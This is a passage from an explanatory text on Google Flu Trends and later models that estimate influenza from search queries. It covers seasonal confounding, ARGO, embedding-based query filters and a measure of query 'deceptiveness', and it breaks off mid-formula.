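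### Changes to Google's search product

Lazer's group suspected that Google's own website contributed to the errors by influencing what people searched for. In June 2011 Google began to suggest further searches next to its results, so someone looking up flu might see a suggestion to search for flu treatments. Google's *Improving health searches, because your health matters* (2012) announced another change on 13 February 2012. People who searched for a symptom would often see a list of conditions that might be causing it, and could use the list to refine their search.

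Suppose that 10,000 people a week search for flu by name and another 20,000 search for "fever". Google then starts to list flu as a possible cause of fever, and a quarter of the people searching for "fever" click on it. Flu searches rise to 15,000 a week, although nobody else has fallen ill. If a model's flu estimate is roughly proportional to flu searches, it rises by about half.

Google routinely made changes of this sort, without flu estimates in mind. Its *Search quality highlights* (2012) listed 40 for February 2012, including changes to related searches and to autocomplete, which finishes a query as the user types.

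The evidence that these changes caused the overestimates is circumstantial. Lazer's group used Google Correlate and found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with Flu Trends' errors. The new features would have encouraged these searches, but people alarmed by the news might also have made them, so the finding does little to separate the two explanations.

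The long run of overestimates began in August 2011, two months after Google introduced the suggested searches and well before the winter of heavy coverage. The list of conditions appeared in February 2012, too late to explain the start of the run, since the estimate was already 65% too high in January. The list could have added to the errors after that.

Google could have tested whether its search suggestions increased flu searches by hiding the suggestions from a random group of users and comparing that group's flu searches with everyone else's. Outsiders could not run this test, and Google did not publish one. Based on the public evidence, the search changes are a plausible cause of the errors in 2011–12, and news coverage probably made those of 2012–13 worse.

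### What the errors showed and the names did not

Reading the list of queries would not have revealed either of these possible causes. "Flu symptoms" looks the same whether it comes from a patient, a worried newspaper reader, or someone who clicked on it in a list of suggestions. It was a sensible feature in 2009 and would have looked equally sensible in 2013. Inspecting the features can reveal a query that was never about flu, but it can't show that the people using a query have changed.

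A model's errors can show whether it is making good use of its data. Each week's error is the model's estimate minus the figure CDC later reports. If the model is using its data well, the errors should look like noise, and the error from two weeks ago should not help predict this week's. Lazer's group found that the errors of Flu Trends were autocorrelated, meaning that an overestimate one week was usually followed by another the next. The size and direction of the errors also varied with the time of year.

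The errors in Google Flu Trends were predictable enough to be partly corrected. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) had no access to the search queries, but corrected each estimate using the estimates and official figures from the preceding weeks. This lowered the mean squared error by 44% in ordinary seasons and by 80% in 2012–13. They concluded that Google could have avoided its extreme failures.

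Looking at a model's errors requires official figures, which come late and which many countries don't have. It can't give a warning before the model has started to go wrong, so it would not have helped in April 2009. It also doesn't show which queries are responsible, because an overestimate caused by the news looks the same as one caused by suggested searches. Finding the cause would have required examining the queries, which Google had not disclosed, as Olson and colleagues complained.

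Google offered a file that it described as the 2009 Flu Trends model's estimates for earlier years, but Lazer and colleagues found that it contained the 2008 model's estimates. They could confirm this only because the Internet Archive had saved an old copy of the Flu Trends site. When they tried to ask Google about it, the feedback form led to a page where the company said it could not reply.

### The revisions of 2013 and 2014

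Google announced a revised US model on 29 October 2013 and applied it to estimates from 1 August. It is not clear what the company changed. Copeland and colleagues had planned to reduce the influence of certain queries during heavy news coverage of flu, and to replace the single sum with Elastic Net. But Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, wrote that the 2013–14 model was retrained while "still using the original method".

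The estimates improved but were still usually too high. Lazer and colleagues counted 23 overestimates in the first 31 weeks, and the estimated peak was about 30% above CDC's. The mean absolute error was 0.211 percentage points, slightly lower than the 0.233 for a model using the time of year and CDC's past reports, but with so few weeks the difference could easily be chance. The errors were still autocorrelated, both nationally and in nine of the ten regions. Lazer and colleagues also worried that the plan to discount searches when media coverage is heavy might make the model underestimate severe epidemics, since these get heavy coverage too.

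Santillana and colleagues published their critique in September 2014. They objected that a single sum hides differences between queries, that Google had relied on opinion to choose them (which is doubtful for the 2009 list), and that the model stayed fixed while people's searches changed. Their alternative started with 100 queries from Google Correlate, used LASSO to give each query its own weight, and recalculated all the weights every week as new CDC figures came in.

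The alternative model was run on past data as if it had been operating since March 2009. Each week's estimate used only official figures that were at least two weeks old, the latest that would have been available. In the first wave of swine flu, its root-mean-square error was 0.2 percentage points, against 0.8 for the live Google Flu Trends service. In the second wave, the errors were 0.6 and 2.3, and in 2012–13 they were 0.9 and 2.2. The alternative was closer to CDC's figure in every week of the 2012–13 season, although its correlation with CDC's figures was slightly lower, at 0.919 against 0.927.

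No one had removed irrelevant queries from the list of 100, which included "harlem globetrotters", "college basketball standings" and "st louis cardinals spring training", so the procedure had to discount them itself. It gave the baseball query a weight near zero almost throughout. It could also adjust when the use of a query changed. Within two weeks of overestimating the 2012–13 peak, at 7.7% instead of 6.1%, it reduced the weight of searches about flu incubation and raised that of "flu symptoms". This handles a changed query much as inspecting errors does, after the first mistakes and without anyone knowing the reason.

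Google took up part of the idea in a US model that Stefansen announced on 31 October 2014. The model would take in CDC's figures during the season, instead of only when Google built it. Kandula and Shaman later found that it was not a marked improvement, and that its errors in 2014–15 were similar to those of some earlier seasons.

They judged the service as a whole more favourably. Officials have to act on CDC's first figure for each week, before late reports correct it. Outside 2012–13, the mean squared error of Flu Trends was about 2.5 times that of CDC's first figures, which makes its typical error about 1.6 times as large, but its estimates came sooner.

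### Benzonatate

A breakdown by query did not appear until 3 August 2015, when Lampos, Miller and colleagues published *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*. They had access to Google's query data, and two of them were members of the Flu Trends team. They rebuilt the Flu Trends model, retrained it before each season and examined its estimates from 4 December 2011 to 28 April 2012, when they were much too high. They measured a query's influence by removing it from the data and checking how much the estimate changed.

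The most influential query was "rsv", short for respiratory syncytial virus, a different virus from flu that also causes winter chest infections. It accounted for 24.5% of the estimate on average. The next four were "flu symptoms" (17.5%), "benzonatate", a prescription cough medicine (6.2%), "symptoms of pneumonia" (6%) and "upper respiratory infection" (3.9%). Only one of the top five was clearly about flu. Here reading the features did find a likely cause of the errors, once the researchers could see how much each query contributed. "Benzonatate" would not have stood out on an unweighted list of 66 queries.

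This breakdown explains the errors of a rebuilt version of the model, and it may or may not apply to the live one. The rebuilt version was wrong by an average of 33.1% in 2011–12 but by only 9.5% in 2012–13, the season when the live model failed worst.

To improve on these results, Lampos and colleagues first dropped every query whose correlation with flu rates was below 0.5. This also removed queries that fell when flu rose, such as searches about treating snake bites, which they suspected only reflected the summer season. They then used Elastic Net to select 316 of the remaining queries for the 2011–12 season, with zero weight on the five queries above. The model's average error that season was 9.8%.

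A more accurate model could still rely on features unrelated to flu. In eight weeks around the peak of 2012–13, the ten most influential queries in the Elastic Net model included "muscle building supplements" and "cold feet", and its error was 31.9%. A third model sorted the same queries into ten clusters and allowed curved relationships between each cluster and flu. Its error over those eight weeks was 14.9%, although 62.3% of its estimate came from a cluster of queries about the "nba injury report". Lampos and colleagues noted that this query is a great indicator of the winter season.

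Someone who read the features would have been right to distrust that model, because a cluster of basketball queries supplied most of its estimate and it could not be expected to follow an outbreak in May. But in January 2013 it was more accurate than the alternatives that used more medical queries, because flu had come in winter. Lampos and colleagues did not think inspection would have fixed Flu Trends. They wrote that people could have removed the unrelated queries by hand, but that a model that adds all searches into one number would still have been too simple.

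Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* announced on 20 August 2015 that the company would stop maintaining its public Flu Trends website. It would instead give the search data to research groups, including Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and CDC's influenza division, to build their own models. Google gave no reason for the decision. It left the old estimates online for public download.

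## Subtracting the seasonal cycle: one hundred queries re-ranked

A basketball query correlates with flu because both follow the calendar. Subtracting the usual yearly pattern from the flu figures leaves the seasonal residual, the variation that pattern doesn't account for, such as a bad winter or an early peak. A basketball query should not correlate with this residual. In *Seasonal Web Search Query Selection for Influenza-Like Illness (ILI) Estimation*, Hansen, Mølbak and colleagues (2017) used US data to test whether the subtraction would bring flu queries to the top of a ranked list, and whether a model built from that list would be more accurate.

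### What Google Correlate returned

The list came from Google Correlate, the public version of the Flu Trends selection method. It returned the best-matching queries, at most 100, for any series a user uploaded, even a random one. *Google Correlate expands to 49 additional countries* (Mohebbi, 2012) reports that people had soon tried it on consumer spending, unemployment and housing inventory.

Hansen and colleagues uploaded the CDC's flu figures from June 2004 to the end of March 2009, just before swine flu arrived. Only 21 of the 100 queries returned were about flu. The published list begins with "florida spring", and more than a quarter of it is about baseball spring training. It also includes "spring break dates", "boys basketball", "wrestling singlets", "golf dome", "snow goose" and "banff film festival". Reading the list would have been enough to reject it as a list of flu queries.

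Even the count of 21 is a little generous, because only 17 of the queries contain "flu" or "influenza". The researchers must have accepted four others, almost certainly "bronchitis", "acute bronchitis" and two prescription cough medicines, "tussionex" and "tessalon". Tessalon is a brand name for benzonatate, which helped inflate the rebuilt Flu Trends model's estimates in 2011–12.

### Two models of an ordinary year

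To subtract the season, one first has to say what an ordinary year looks like. Hansen and colleagues did this in two ways. The first was an equation that Robert Serfling published in 1963 for estimating excess deaths from pneumonia and influenza:

ILI in week t = β0 + β1 t + β2 sin(2πt/52) + β3 cos(2πt/52) + error

The β1 term allows for a steady rise or fall over the years. The sine and cosine terms add up to a single yearly wave, and fitting β2 and β3 sets its height and the week it peaks. The wave always rises and falls at the same rate, but real flu seasons may not, and they tend to have sharper peaks.

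The second model was the average of past years, calculated week by week. Its value for the first week of February, for example, was the mean of that week's figures across all the training years. This model can fit a seasonal cycle of any shape, but with less than five years of data, each value was an average of only four or five numbers.

An invented example with four readings a year shows how the subtraction works. The numbers are percentages of doctor visits.

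| | Autumn | Winter | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu, year 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Flu, year 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Flu, year 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Average year | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Residual, year 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Residual, year 2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual, year 3 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose that searches for basketball run 2, 5, 3, 1 every year. Searches for "flu" match the flu figures except in autumn, when they are two points higher because people look for vaccinations. Over the twelve readings, basketball has a correlation of 0.88 with flu and the flu query has 0.87, so ordinary correlation ranks basketball first. The flu query's correlation with the residual is 0.48, and basketball's is exactly zero.

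Any query that repeats exactly every year scores zero against the yearly-average residual, whatever its shape. The residuals in each column add up to zero because they are deviations from that column's average. Such a query multiplies every residual in a column by the same number, so the products also add up to zero.

The Serfling residual doesn't have this property. If flu peaks more sharply than the fitted wave, part of the peak stays in the residual every February, and a query that also peaks sharply every February will correlate with it.

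### Nineteen of the top twenty-one

Hansen and colleagues ranked the 100 queries four ways, by correlation with each seasonal model and with each residual. Ranking by similarity to the season moved the flu queries down the list, as expected. Ranking by the Serfling residual did no better than Google Correlate's original order and sometimes did worse, probably because of the leftover peaks.

With the yearly-average residual, 19 of the top 21 queries concerned flu, and all 21 flu queries were in the top 23. The procedure used no information about what any query meant. It separated "flu duration" from "golf dome" using only the differences between five ordinary winters before the pandemic.

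Subtracting the seasonal cycle was not enough to separate flu from other winter illness. If the 21 queries included "bronchitis" and the cough medicines, those ranked near the top as well. More people have bronchitis in a severe flu winter, so the "bronchitis" query passes this test. Yet bronchitis searches were among those that fell short in 2009.

### Fewer flu queries, smaller errors

The researchers then built models from each ranking and tested them on data from April 2009 to July 2015. They fitted the models with LASSO, refitting each one every week to the latest 104 weeks of data. One type of model used only queries, while the others also used CDC's figures for the previous 52 weeks or the previous three. The table gives each model's root mean squared error in percentage points of doctor visits, with the number of queries offered to the model in brackets.

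| Order of the queries | Queries only | With 52 past weeks | With 3 past weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Correlate's order | 0.413 (33) | 0.309 (68) | 0.312 (46) |
| Yearly-average residual | 0.390 (79) | 0.309 (49) | 0.310 (47) |
| Serfling residual | 0.407 (98) | 0.309 (98) | 0.312 (98) |
| Yearly-average season | 0.394 (96) | 0.311 (100) | 0.298 (68) |
| Serfling season | 0.398 (97) | 0.280 (5) | 0.280 (11) |
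| No queries | – | 0.348 | 0.333 |

Without past flu data, the yearly-average residual gave the lowest error. With past flu data, the best models used the queries that most resembled a plain yearly wave. Two models had an error of 0.280. One used five queries, only three of which concerned flu, and the other used eleven, only four of which did.

The first of these results is weaker evidence that relevance helps than it looks. Of the 79 queries available to the best queries-only model, at least 58 did not concern flu, since only 21 in the whole list did. The researchers also seem to have picked the number of queries that gave the lowest error on the test weeks. If so, each figure is the best of up to 100 attempts, and gaps of one or two thousandths are meaningless. The drop to 0.280 is much larger, but only one of the two seasonal rankings produced it.

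Hansen and colleagues suggested that such models do well when flu is strongly seasonal, but left further explanation to future work. A likely reason is that a seasonal query indicates the time of year. Suppose last week's figure was 3%. In December flu is usually rising, so a good estimate for this week might be 3.4%, while in March it is usually falling and 2.6% might be better. Searches for spring training are rare in December and common in March, so a model that gives them a negative weight can raise its estimate in December and lower it in March. The query contains no information about flu patients, but it reduces the error in every ordinary year.

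The adjustment goes wrong when flu doesn't follow its usual timing. In 2009 the autumn wave peaked in October, so flu was falling by early December, but the same seasonal signal would have pushed the estimate up. The seasonal signal can also change. Hansen and colleagues point out that a new high school basketball schedule would alter a flu estimate that relied on basketball searches.

They expected models built on seasonal queries to do much worse if flu departed strongly from its usual pattern, and said this had rarely happened in their data. But their test period included the whole swine flu pandemic, and these models still had the lowest error overall. The pandemic months made up only about an eighth of the test, and the paper gives no separate error for them, so the models may have done badly then and made up for it later. Including last week's official figure in a model also limits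 the damage from a spurious query, because the query then affects only the adjustment from one week to the next. The queries set the whole level of the estimate in a model that uses only searches, as Flu Trends did.

### ARGO: refitting every week

The models with 52 past weeks copied the design of ARGO, short for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data". Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, extended the weekly-refitted alternative to Flu Trends that Santillana had helped to develop a year earlier. The main addition was CDC's own past figures:

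logit(ILI in week t) = μ + Σ αⱼ × logit(ILI in week t − j) + Σ βᵢ × log(searches for query i in week t) + error

The first sum covers the previous 52 weeks and the second covers 100 queries. Each week, ARGO refits the formula to the latest 104 weeks, using LASSO with the same penalty on both sums. On average it kept 14 of the 100 queries, compared with 38 for the earlier alternative. Many queries added nothing once the model had the recent flu figures.

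Yang and colleagues justified this form with a model in which flu drives searches, so each query's volume in a given week depends only on how much flu there is that week. That is a reasonable simplification for "flu symptoms" but false for a query about wrestling, whose volume depends on the date.

From the end of March 2009 to July 2015, ARGO's root mean squared error was about 0.21 percentage points. Repeating the previous week's CDC figure gave an error of 0.35, and the latest version of Flu Trends gave 0.77. In 2012–13, when Flu Trends failed worst, the errors were 0.34 for ARGO and 2.2 for Flu Trends. These figures assume that CDC's number for the previous week is always available, but it sometimes takes longer to arrive.

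Refitting lets the model correct for its errors. In the week ending 2 May 2009, ARGO underestimated swine flu because past figures for spring lowered the estimate. A week later, refitting had shifted some weight from the past figures to the searches. In the 2012–13 season, a surge of searches caused errors in all the search-based models at the peak. Yang and colleagues report that ARGO missed the peak by one week, the earlier alternative by two and Flu Trends by about four.

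But refitting helps only after the first mistakes. It also gives no reason to drop a seasonal query while the seasons stay regular, because the query lowers the error week after week. A 104-week window contains only about two winters, so by 2012 the pandemic had dropped out of the training data, along with the best evidence against queries that only follow the calendar.

ARGO had some protection from this because Yang and colleagues replaced its list of queries once. The first list came from Google Correlate, using flu figures up to March 2009, and included "march vacation", "virginia wrestling" and "aloha ski". ARGO often gave such queries zero weight. The second list used figures up to May 2010 and is almost entirely about flu, fever and thermometers. The extra fourteen months of data, which included a pandemic, had removed the sports and holiday queries without anyone subtracting the seasonal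 cycle or reading the queries. This supports the view that the pandemic data cleaned up Google's own list in 2009, since both ARGO lists came from the same tool and only the flu series was longer.

The list may also explain why ARGO did better than the copy that Hansen and colleagues built. The copy kept its pre-pandemic list, full of spring-training queries, for all six years. With all 100 queries, its error was 0.310 over nearly the same weeks. The two papers' figures are comparable, since both imply an error of 0.333 for a model with only the past three weeks of flu data. The copy also differed from ARGO in other ways, such as how it transformed the data, so the list may not account for the whole gap.

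The contrast is even sharper between the two pre-pandemic lists, which both came from Google Correlate and used flu figures ending in March 2009. About 18 of the queries on ARGO's list have nothing to do with illness, compared with 79 on the other. The most obvious difference in the data is that ARGO's series started in January 2004 and the other in June. The 2003–04 flu season had peaked early, in December, so flu was already low by spring training. The five extra months are probably a large part of why baseball is missing from ARGO's list, because they include a spring in which spring training did not coincide with high flu levels.

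### The same subtraction on 2.5 million queries

Hansen and colleagues subtracted the seasonal cycle from only 100 queries, all of which Google Correlate had already selected because they tracked flu. Tran and Sakuma (2019), in *Seasonal-adjustment Based Feature Selection Method for Predicting Epidemic*, applied the same ranking to the 2.5 million most common queries on Yahoo! Japan. It selected 99 queries for flu, six of which were about flu. For eight of the nine other diseases they studied, it selected no queries about the disease.

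The failure happens because a residual is mostly small, irregular movements, and among millions of queries, many will match them by chance over a few hundred weeks. The queries on the original list were already known to follow flu as a whole, so the residual was needed only to separate flu queries from seasonal ones.

Tran and Sakuma's own method makes a query pass both tests. They split the flu series into a trend (the average of the past 52 weeks), a seasonal pattern (the average year once the trend is removed) and an irregular part, which is what remains. They do the same to every query, whereas Hansen and colleagues had left each query's own season in place. To estimate the irregular part of an epidemic, they score each query as

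score = r(irregular parts) × r(seasonal patterns)

and they set the second correlation to zero if it is negative. A query about an actress might match the irregular part of an outbreak by luck, but its seasonal pattern will rarely match too, so its score stays low. The season, which let basketball into the earlier models, here helps to keep accidental matches out.

This worked for flu. The method selected 28 queries for the trend and 12 for the irregular part, all of them about flu, and had the lowest percentage error of the four methods tested, at 30%. A version of the original Flu Trends method also selected only flu queries, seven of them, but had the highest error, at 92%. Elastic Net selected 27 queries, nine of them about flu, and had an error of 58%.

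For chickenpox, Tran and Sakuma's method selected "electric toothbrush", "playstation 3 torne" and a query for song lyrics. Only seven of its 18 selections concerned the disease, yet its error of 35% was again the lowest. The Flu Trends method had six relevant queries out of seven and an error of 43%. A model with a smaller share of relevant queries can therefore predict better, at least over the 94 weeks of this test, which ran from March 2014 to the end of 2015 and included no flu pandemic. Tran and Sakuma's method carries the old seasonal pattern forward unchanged, so in an outbreak at another time of year the irregular part would have to account for the whole difference.

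### Google Trends after Correlate

Google discontinued Correlate in 2019, and researchers now depend on Google Trends, whose data have become worse. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, downloaded data for the same 161 flu-related keywords in 52 places several times in early 2024. In the 11 February download, 64% of the values were zero, which Google reports when there are too few searches. Two weeks later the share was 84%, and it stayed at about that level.

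Their remedy has three steps. First, they group keywords whose series move together and ask Google Trends for the combined searches, which are more often above the reporting threshold. In Tennessee, the series for "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had 96%, 63% and 86% zeros separately, but 40% when combined. Second, they smooth the noisy series, using only past values to keep out future information. Third, they remove long-term trends, which can come from changes in how Google collects data.

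They tested the result by forecasting US flu hospitalisations one week ahead from October 2022 to April 2024. Adding raw search data to a model of past hospitalisations raised its mean squared error by 54% nationally, while adding the cleaned data lowered it by 58%. At state level, the raw data raised the error by 22% and the cleaned data lowered it by 24%. The national figure is less certain than it looks, because it covers only two seasons and one of the two significance tests found no difference. In the version published in 2026, Djorno and colleagues forecast up to three weeks ahead with several kinds of model and still found that cleaning helped, but concluded more cautiously that raw data "often degrades performance in statistical models".

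None of the three steps is designed to remove the seasonal cycle. Removing a multi-year trend leaves the yearly cycle in place, and the team then kept the series that correlated best with hospitalisations, the same kind of selection that picked basketball queries earlier. They started from keywords related to flu and limited the search to Google's "Cold and Flu" category, so fewer sports queries were available. Some unrelated terms still got through, and the team did not remove them by hand. Combining keywords also makes the features harder to interpret. Across all the places, 8,841 sparse keywords went into 341 groups, about 26 to a group, and the model gives each group a single weight, so a reader can't see how much any one keyword contributes.

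## Filtering queries by meaning: flu models for England and the United States

Subtracting the seasonal cycle sorts queries by their search volumes alone. A person reading a list of queries judges them by meaning instead, crossing out "golf dome" without checking how often people searched for it. A semantic filter automates this judgment by keeping or dropping features according to how close their meaning is to the target.

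The crudest semantic filter is a keyword rule, like the one Polgreen and colleagues used on Yahoo queries, which excludes "fever" because it doesn't contain the word "flu". A better filter needs to score how closely each query relates to flu, so that "fever" can score well. Researchers in London based such scores on the language used on Twitter, and a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory based them on Wikipedia's categories.

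### Scoring queries against a list of words

The London study, *Enhancing Feature Selection Using Word Embeddings*, was by Lampos, Zou and Cox (2017). Lampos had also led the earlier work that found "rsv" and "benzonatate" in the rebuilt Flu Trends model. The new study estimated how many people per 100,000 in England saw a doctor for flu-like illness each week. It started with 35,572 candidate Google queries and used weekly data from January 2007 to August 2015.

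To measure meaning, the researchers used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They computed theirs from 215 million tweets by people in the UK, on the assumption that people write searches as informally as they write tweets. An algorithm called word2vec gave each of 137,421 words a list of 512 numbers, and words that turned up in similar company got similar lists. The embedding of a query was the average of the embeddings of its words. (When the researchers tried using the embeddings themselves as the model's inputs, the estimates got worse.)

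They then described the target with two short lists. The positive words were "flu", "#flu", "fever", "flu medicine", "gp" (the British term for a family doctor) and "hospital". The negative words were "ebola", to keep out other infections, "wikipedia", to keep out people who were only looking things up, and "bieber", because fans of the singer Justin Bieber talk about "Bieber fever". Each query got a score:

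score = (sum of similarities to the positive words) / (sum of similarities to the negative words + 0.001)

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. There are six positive words and three negative ones, so a query equally similar to all nine scores about 2. A query with a similarity of 0.8 to each positive word and 0.6 to each negative one scores 4.8/1.801, or 2.67. The 35,572 queries had a mean score of 2.165 and a standard deviation of 0.191, so this query is about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean.

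The highest-scoring queries included "cold flu medicine", "flu aches" and "home remedy for sinus infection". They also included "cold sore medication", although cold sores come from a herpes virus. Averaging the words probably caused this, since "cold" and "medication" are each close to flu on their own.

The researchers tested their models on three flu seasons, 2012–13 to 2014–15, training each time on all the earlier weeks. Most of the models used Elastic Net. With all 35,572 queries as candidates, its average error was 4.442 consultations per 100,000 people. Keeping only the queries that scored at least 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for similarity in meaning to flu reduced the error to 3.006. But many queries about flu don't follow it very closely, and keeping the queries whose past correlation with flu was above 0.4, regardless of meaning, reduced the error further, to 2.137.

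Lampos and colleagues therefore combined correlation with meaning. They kept a query only if its correlation with flu exceeded a given threshold and its meaning score was more than one standard deviation above the mean, a cutoff of about 2.36. The table gives the average error for each correlation threshold, with and without the meaning score.

| Minimum correlation with flu | Correlation only | Correlation and meaning |
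|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.864 | 2.772 |
| 0.1 | 4.639 | 2.206 |
| 0.2 | 3.861 | 2.122 |
| 0.3 | 2.199 | 1.880 |
| 0.4 | 2.137 | 2.119 |
| 0.5 | 2.245 | 2.347 |
| 0.6 | 2.577 | 2.962 |
| 0.7 | 3.853 | 3.855 |

The lowest error fell from 2.137 to 1.880, a 12% reduction that was not statistically significant. Both figures are the best of eight attempts on the same three seasons, so errors would probably have been larger on a new season.

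With a loose correlation threshold, filtering by the meaning score cut the error by half or more. At a threshold of 0.4 it hardly mattered, and above that it made the estimates slightly worse, because few queries were left and the filter removed some useful ones. A strict correlation threshold seems to give much of the same benefit as a semantic filter, at least over these three seasons, in which flu came in winter as usual.

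The gain was clearer in a nonlinear model. The researchers used a Gaussian process, which assumes no fixed formula and in effect estimates a new week from past weeks with similar search frequencies. Its best error was 2.197 without the meaning score and 1.567 with it, a reduction of 28.7% (p = .0091). Elastic Net can give a bad query a weight of zero, but this Gaussian process had no separate weight for each query. It measured the similarity between two weeks over all its queries at once, so a query about a singer counted as much as one about fever. This may be why the filter helped more here. Without the filter, the nonlinear model seldom beat the linear one, which the researchers took as an indirect sign that some of its features were inappropriate.

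The p-value comes from a t-test, which assumes that the errors are independent. Flu models tend to be wrong in the same direction for weeks at a time, so if the researchers ran the test on weekly errors, as seems likely, the true p-value is probably higher.

### Heating oil and celebrities

The researchers also read the queries that the filter had removed and checked their weights in the model that used only correlation. In the model for 2012–13, "heating oil" had 21% as much weight as the top query, and a query naming a professor had 70%. In the model for 2014–15, a query consisting only of a person's name had the largest positive weight. The researchers withheld the names. One query about a celebrity accounted for an estimated 47.52% of the model's flu figure for the third week of the 2012–13 season, which was too high.

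Anyone reading the list would have noticed these bad queries, and reading it would have been quick because the correlation-only model used only 65 queries on average. But an automatic rule can check the whole pool of candidates each time someone refits the model, which matters because the bad queries changed from season to season, from "night vision" to "size conversion" to "acia berry".

"Heating oil" was selected because searches for it rise in winter, as they do for basketball. The names look more like coincidences, some of which the swine flu pandemic may have helped to produce. "Heal the world" and "beat it" both had positive weights, and both are songs by Michael Jackson, who died in June 2009, a few weeks before swine flu reached its summer peak in England. Data from the pandemic months had probably removed sports and holidays from Google's American lists, but a single sharp wave of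 illness can also match unrelated searches that happened to rise at the same time.

The filter removed some queries about flu, including "flu season", "flu vaccine nhs" and "swine flu vaccine side effects". Lampos and colleagues thought it was right to remove them, since people ask about vaccination well before flu arrives. Removing "normal temperature" is harder to defend, because a parent with a feverish child might well search for it.

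### Someone still has to choose the words

No one reads the queries any more, but someone had to know about Bieber fever to put "bieber" on the list of negative words. To see how much the choice of words matters, the researchers repeated the linear experiment with other lists. The table shows the lowest error for each list and how many of the queries it kept were also kept with the original words.

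| What the words described | Queries in common with the original | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Flu, original words | 100% | 1.880 |
| Flu, second list | 98.6% | 1.864 |
| Flu, third list | 98.4% | 1.788 |
| Flu, original words, embeddings from Wikipedia | 94.2% | 2.116 |
| Infectious disease | 87.5% | 2.084 |
| Health in general | 43.1% | 2.237 |
| Stomach illness | 8.3% | 5.217 |

The list for stomach illness had "vomit" and "salmonella" among its positive words and "flu" among its negative ones. Using it nearly tripled the error, which shows that the score responds to the topic, as it should. But it also means the filter selects queries for whatever topic it is given. The right words are easy to think of for flu, but they would be much harder to choose for a target such as consumer confidence, where nobody is sure which searches ought to matter.

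The broad list for general health gave an error of 2.237, slightly worse than using no semantic filter. Taking the embeddings from Wikipedia instead of Twitter changed only about 6% of the queries but removed nearly all of the 12% gain, so that gain is not a firm basis for preferring one linear model to another.

The same group later used a simpler filter with two context words, "flu" and "fever", and no negative ones. In *Transfer learning for unsupervised influenza-like illness models from online search data*, Zou, Lampos and Cox trained a model on American searches and transferred it to France, Spain and Australia by pairing each American query with a local one. They paired queries by meaning, by the timing of the searches, or by a mixture of both. For France, an equal mixture gave an average error 27% lower than meaning alone and 45% lower than timing alone.

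Some pairs that were close in meaning still contributed to errors. In the ten weeks with the largest errors in France, 13% of the estimate came from pairing "24 hour flu" with "grippe intestinale" (a stomach bug). In Australia, pairing "child temperature" with "warmer" supplied about 10% of the estimate in the worst weeks. Zou and colleagues found these problems by reading the pairs afterwards, as one would read a list of features.

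### Deceptiveness

A semantic filter rests on the assumption that queries close in meaning to the target are less likely to let a model down. The Los Alamos group tried to separate the two ideas by giving the danger its own measure. Priedhorsky, Osthus and colleagues (2017), in *Deceptiveness of internet data for disease surveillance*, divided the volume of any query in a given week into three parts. The signal is the searches that people made because they or someone near them was ill. Systematic noise is the searches with some other regular cause, such as news or advertising, and random noise is ordinary fluctuation. Deceptiveness is the share of noise:

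deceptiveness = (|systematic noise| + |random noise|) / (|signal| + |systematic noise| + |random noise|)

Suppose people search for "flu" 1,000 times one week in October. If 500 of the searches come from illness, 400 from a vaccination campaign and 100 from chance, the query's deceptiveness that week is 0.5, the fraction of searches not caused by illness. The group rated a query by its worst week, because one bad week can produce a bad estimate. They defined the deceptiveness of a whole model in the same way, as the fraction of its estimate that comes from noise. A model can lower that fraction by giving noisy queries small weights.

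The October example is invented because search logs don't record why people searched. Official flu figures can't show this either, since a query that only follows the winter can match them as well as one that follows flu. The group called the true value "fundamentally unknowable, even with perfect reference data". They compared a model that estimates flu correctly from basketball searches to what philosophers call a Gettier case, a true belief that is backed by evidence but isn't knowledge, because the evidence is unrelated to what makes it true.

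Occasionally a simple count gives a good idea of how deceptive a feature is. People requested the English Wikipedia article on rabies 1.6 million times in 2013, and the United States had two cases of rabies that year. Almost all of those requests must have been noise, so the article's deceptiveness as a measure of rabies in the United States was close to 1, even though few pages could be closer in meaning to the target.

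### Distance on Wikipedia

No such count is available for flu queries, so the group needed a substitute. In *Estimating influenza incidence using search query deceptiveness and generalized ridge regression* (2019), Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues used how closely each query was related to flu. They were worried about correlations like the one other researchers had found between flu and tweets about zombies. They counted 33 of the 100 queries that had best matched flu for Google as weakly related to it or unrelated.

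They began with the Wikipedia article "Influenza" and the 572 articles it linked to. Wikipedia's editors file each article under categories, which belong to broader categories, and so on up to the top. "Influenza" is in "Healthcare-associated infections", which is in "Infectious diseases", which is in "Diseases and disorders". The distance of an article is the number of levels one has to climb from "Influenza" to reach a category that the two share. "Infection" is filed directly under "Infectious diseases", so its distance is 2. The distances ran from 1 to 7, and a formula turned them into estimates of deceptiveness:

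estimated deceptiveness = 0.05 + 0.9 × (distance − 1)/6

This gives 0.05 for the closest articles, 0.95 for the most distant, and steps of 0.15 in between.

A program then turned each article's title into a search query, which sometimes went wrong. The article "Sense (molecular biology)" became the query "sense", so an everyday word with many uses was given the distance of a technical article about genes. The researchers also tried topics, which are Google's groupings of searches about the same thing. Topics avoid some of these mix-ups, but people had to match them to the articles by hand. After dropping queries with too little data, the researchers had 457 query strings and 349 topics.

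Wikipedia's categories don't always group articles by subject. About 20,000 articles belong to a category for well-written articles, which would put any two of them at a distance of 1. This wasn't a problem here because "Influenza" wasn't in that category.

### A penalty for each query

The English filter either kept a query or removed it. Priedhorsky and colleagues mostly preferred to keep every query and trust some less than others. They started from ridge regression, which chooses the coefficients β that minimise

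Σ (ILI − estimate)² + λ Σ βᵢ²

The first sum is the usual squared error. The second is a penalty on large coefficients, and λ sets its strength. Unlike LASSO, ridge regression makes coefficients small without setting them to exactly zero, and it tends to spread weight evenly over queries that move together. Generalised ridge regression gives each query its own multiplier κ:

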